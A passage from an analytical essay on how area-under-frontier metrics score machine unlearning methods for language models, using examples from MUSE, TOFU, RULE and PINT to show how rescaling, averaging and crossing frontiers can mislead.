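Both averages look close to perfect, but even an indiscriminate method, one that destroys forget-set and retain-set knowledge in equal proportion, would score far above zero. If the target is to have no forget-set knowledge left, that method's frontier is a straight line from full utility down to none, and the area is 0.5. The area is higher if the target is a retrained model that can still answer some of the forget-set questions. On the MUSE news articles, the retrained model gets 52% of the original's forget-set score (33.1 against 63.9). The indiscriminate method would reach that target with 52% of its utility left, giving an area of about 0.76, so only areas between 0.76 and 1 indicate selective forgetting on that benchmark.

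Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, also take an area of 0.5 to mean that both kinds of knowledge are disappearing at the same rate. But they were comparing different starting models, so their curves started in different places. Llama-2-7B scored 0.47 on unseen wordings of invented facts after training on one description of each fact, and 0.68 after training on several paraphrases. Wu and colleagues therefore report two areas, and someone choosing how to train a model needs both. The first is calculated after dividing every score by the starting model's, and shows how selective the forgetting was. The second uses the raw scores and shows how much knowledge was left.

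#### Averaging across benchmarks

Before averaging, Shkabrii and colleagues merge the three TOFU forget sets into one value. This is sensible, because the three tests are very similar and would otherwise make up three eighths of the average. Merging them leaves six values, which raises the weight of the Gaussian poisons, where PINT has its largest lead, from an eighth to a sixth.

An average lead of 0.05 across six benchmarks adds up to 0.30, which could come from a small lead on every benchmark or from one very large lead and five ties. Only the areas for each benchmark, which Shkabrii and colleagues also publish, show which is the case.

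Their overview figure has one axis per benchmark and rescales the areas on each, so that the best method scores 1 and the worst 0:

(area − worst area) / (best area − worst area).

This rescaling keeps differences readable on every benchmark, but it hides how large they are. Areas of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do areas of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90. A gap of 0.02, which another random seed might reverse, looks the same as a gap of 0.50.

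The rescaled scores also depend on which methods are compared. Adding a fourth method with an area of 0.50 to the first group raises the rescaled score of the method at 0.90 from 0 to 0.95, even though that method's own results haven't changed.

Averaging rescaled areas can reverse a ranking. Suppose one method has an area of 0.91 on two benchmarks and 0.60 on a third, while another has 0.90 on all three. The first method has the higher rescaled average (0.67 against 0.33) but the lower ordinary average (0.81 against 0.90). The figures of 0.95 and 0.90 for PINT and its closest rival are ordinary averages, so they don't have this problem.

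### What the area still averages

The area fixes one fault of composite scores by using the whole frontier. Nobody has to choose a single setting to represent each method, and a harsh setting such as B3 adds something to the area.

But the area is still an average. If users' required levels of forgetting are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the area counted from the origin is the average utility they would get from the method, with zero for anyone whose requirement it can't meet. A user who needs a forgetting score of 0.05 counts as much as one who needs 0.90, even though hardly anyone would bother with unlearning for a score of 0.05.

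Splitting up B's lead over A shows the effect.

| Levels of forgetting | A's best utility | B's best utility | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.0060 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.96 | +0.0165 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.0025 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.0125 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.0100 |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | not reached | 0.60 | +0.0120 |

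About three quarters of B's lead comes from forgetting scores below 0.75. The frontiers cross at 0.75 and again at 0.85, and between 0.80 and 0.85 method A keeps 0.25 more utility than B. The total areas, 0.8325 for A and 0.8620 for B, don't show where the frontiers cross or how much each method leads by in each range.

Zitzler and Thiele warned that the measure may give more weight to parts of a frontier that bulge outwards than to parts that dip inwards. If A2's utility were 0.78, it would lie in an inward dip, and adding it to B's points would raise the area by only 0.009. Yet anyone who needs a forgetting score between 0.80 and 0.85 would get 0.18 more utility from A2 than from B3.

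### Making the area more informative

Restricting the area to a stated acceptable region excludes models that nobody would deploy. It also makes the judgement of what is acceptable explicit, so readers can disagree with it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, do this for a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to refuse questions about forgotten topics. They calculate the area using only models with a retain score above a threshold, which they raise from 0.4 to 0.7. They start at 0.4 because they consider models below that level to have collapsed. RULE has the largest area at every threshold, while the areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO are zero at thresholds of 0.6 and above.

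Those zeros are odd, because the paper's main results give gradient ascent a retain score of 0.798 and SimNPO 0.765. The plotted runs may have been different ones. Another possible explanation is that the calculation joins the points with lines, in which case a single remaining point has no area. With rectangles, counted from a retain score of 0.6, SimNPO's main result would cover

(1 − 0.401) × (0.765 − 0.6) = 0.099,

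and the version of RULE trained with an algorithm called GRPO would also cover 0.099. A restricted area therefore needs several runs inside the region, and the paper should state how it was calculated.

A gentler option is to weight the area. *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) notes that the ordinary hypervolume "inherently introduces a specific preference". Its weighted version counts some regions more than others and still respects dominance, as long as every region has some weight. For unlearning, the weights could reflect how often users need each level of forgetting, although this would require data on those needs.

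Plotting the frontiers beside their areas shows where the methods' frontiers cross. Khan and colleagues shade the acceptable region on their plots and also list the unfiltered frontier, so readers who set a different limit can still use the results.

Where there is no room for a plot, Zitzler and Thiele's second measure is a good substitute. It is the share of one method's points that the other method's points dominate or equal. B's points cover two of A's three, and A's cover one of B's three. Since neither share is zero, each method is better somewhere, which the areas alone don't show. The shares don't show how much better, so they are best reported with the area.

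*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) applies a similar idea to single points, scoring each method by the share of its rivals that it dominates. In the MUSE news table near the start, NPO with a drift penalty would score two sevenths and the ruined gradient ascent model zero. Gradient ascent with a drift penalty and Who's Harry Potter would each score one seventh, although only Who's Harry Potter is on the frontier.

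For a developer who has to reach a fixed forgetting target, the utility left at that target matters more than the area under the frontier. Suppose one method keeps 95% of the original utility until it is 90% of the way to the target, then drops to 30%, while another keeps 85% all the way. The first has the larger area (0.885 against 0.85), but the second is far better for this developer because it retains much more utility at the target.

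The PINT results are also easier to interpret this way. PINT's lead on the Gaussian poisons, 91% of the original utility against 63%, is more informative to a developer than a lead of 0.05 in average area. An average of 0.95 also does not show that PINT, like every other method, loses at least a third of its utility on the MUSE news questions.
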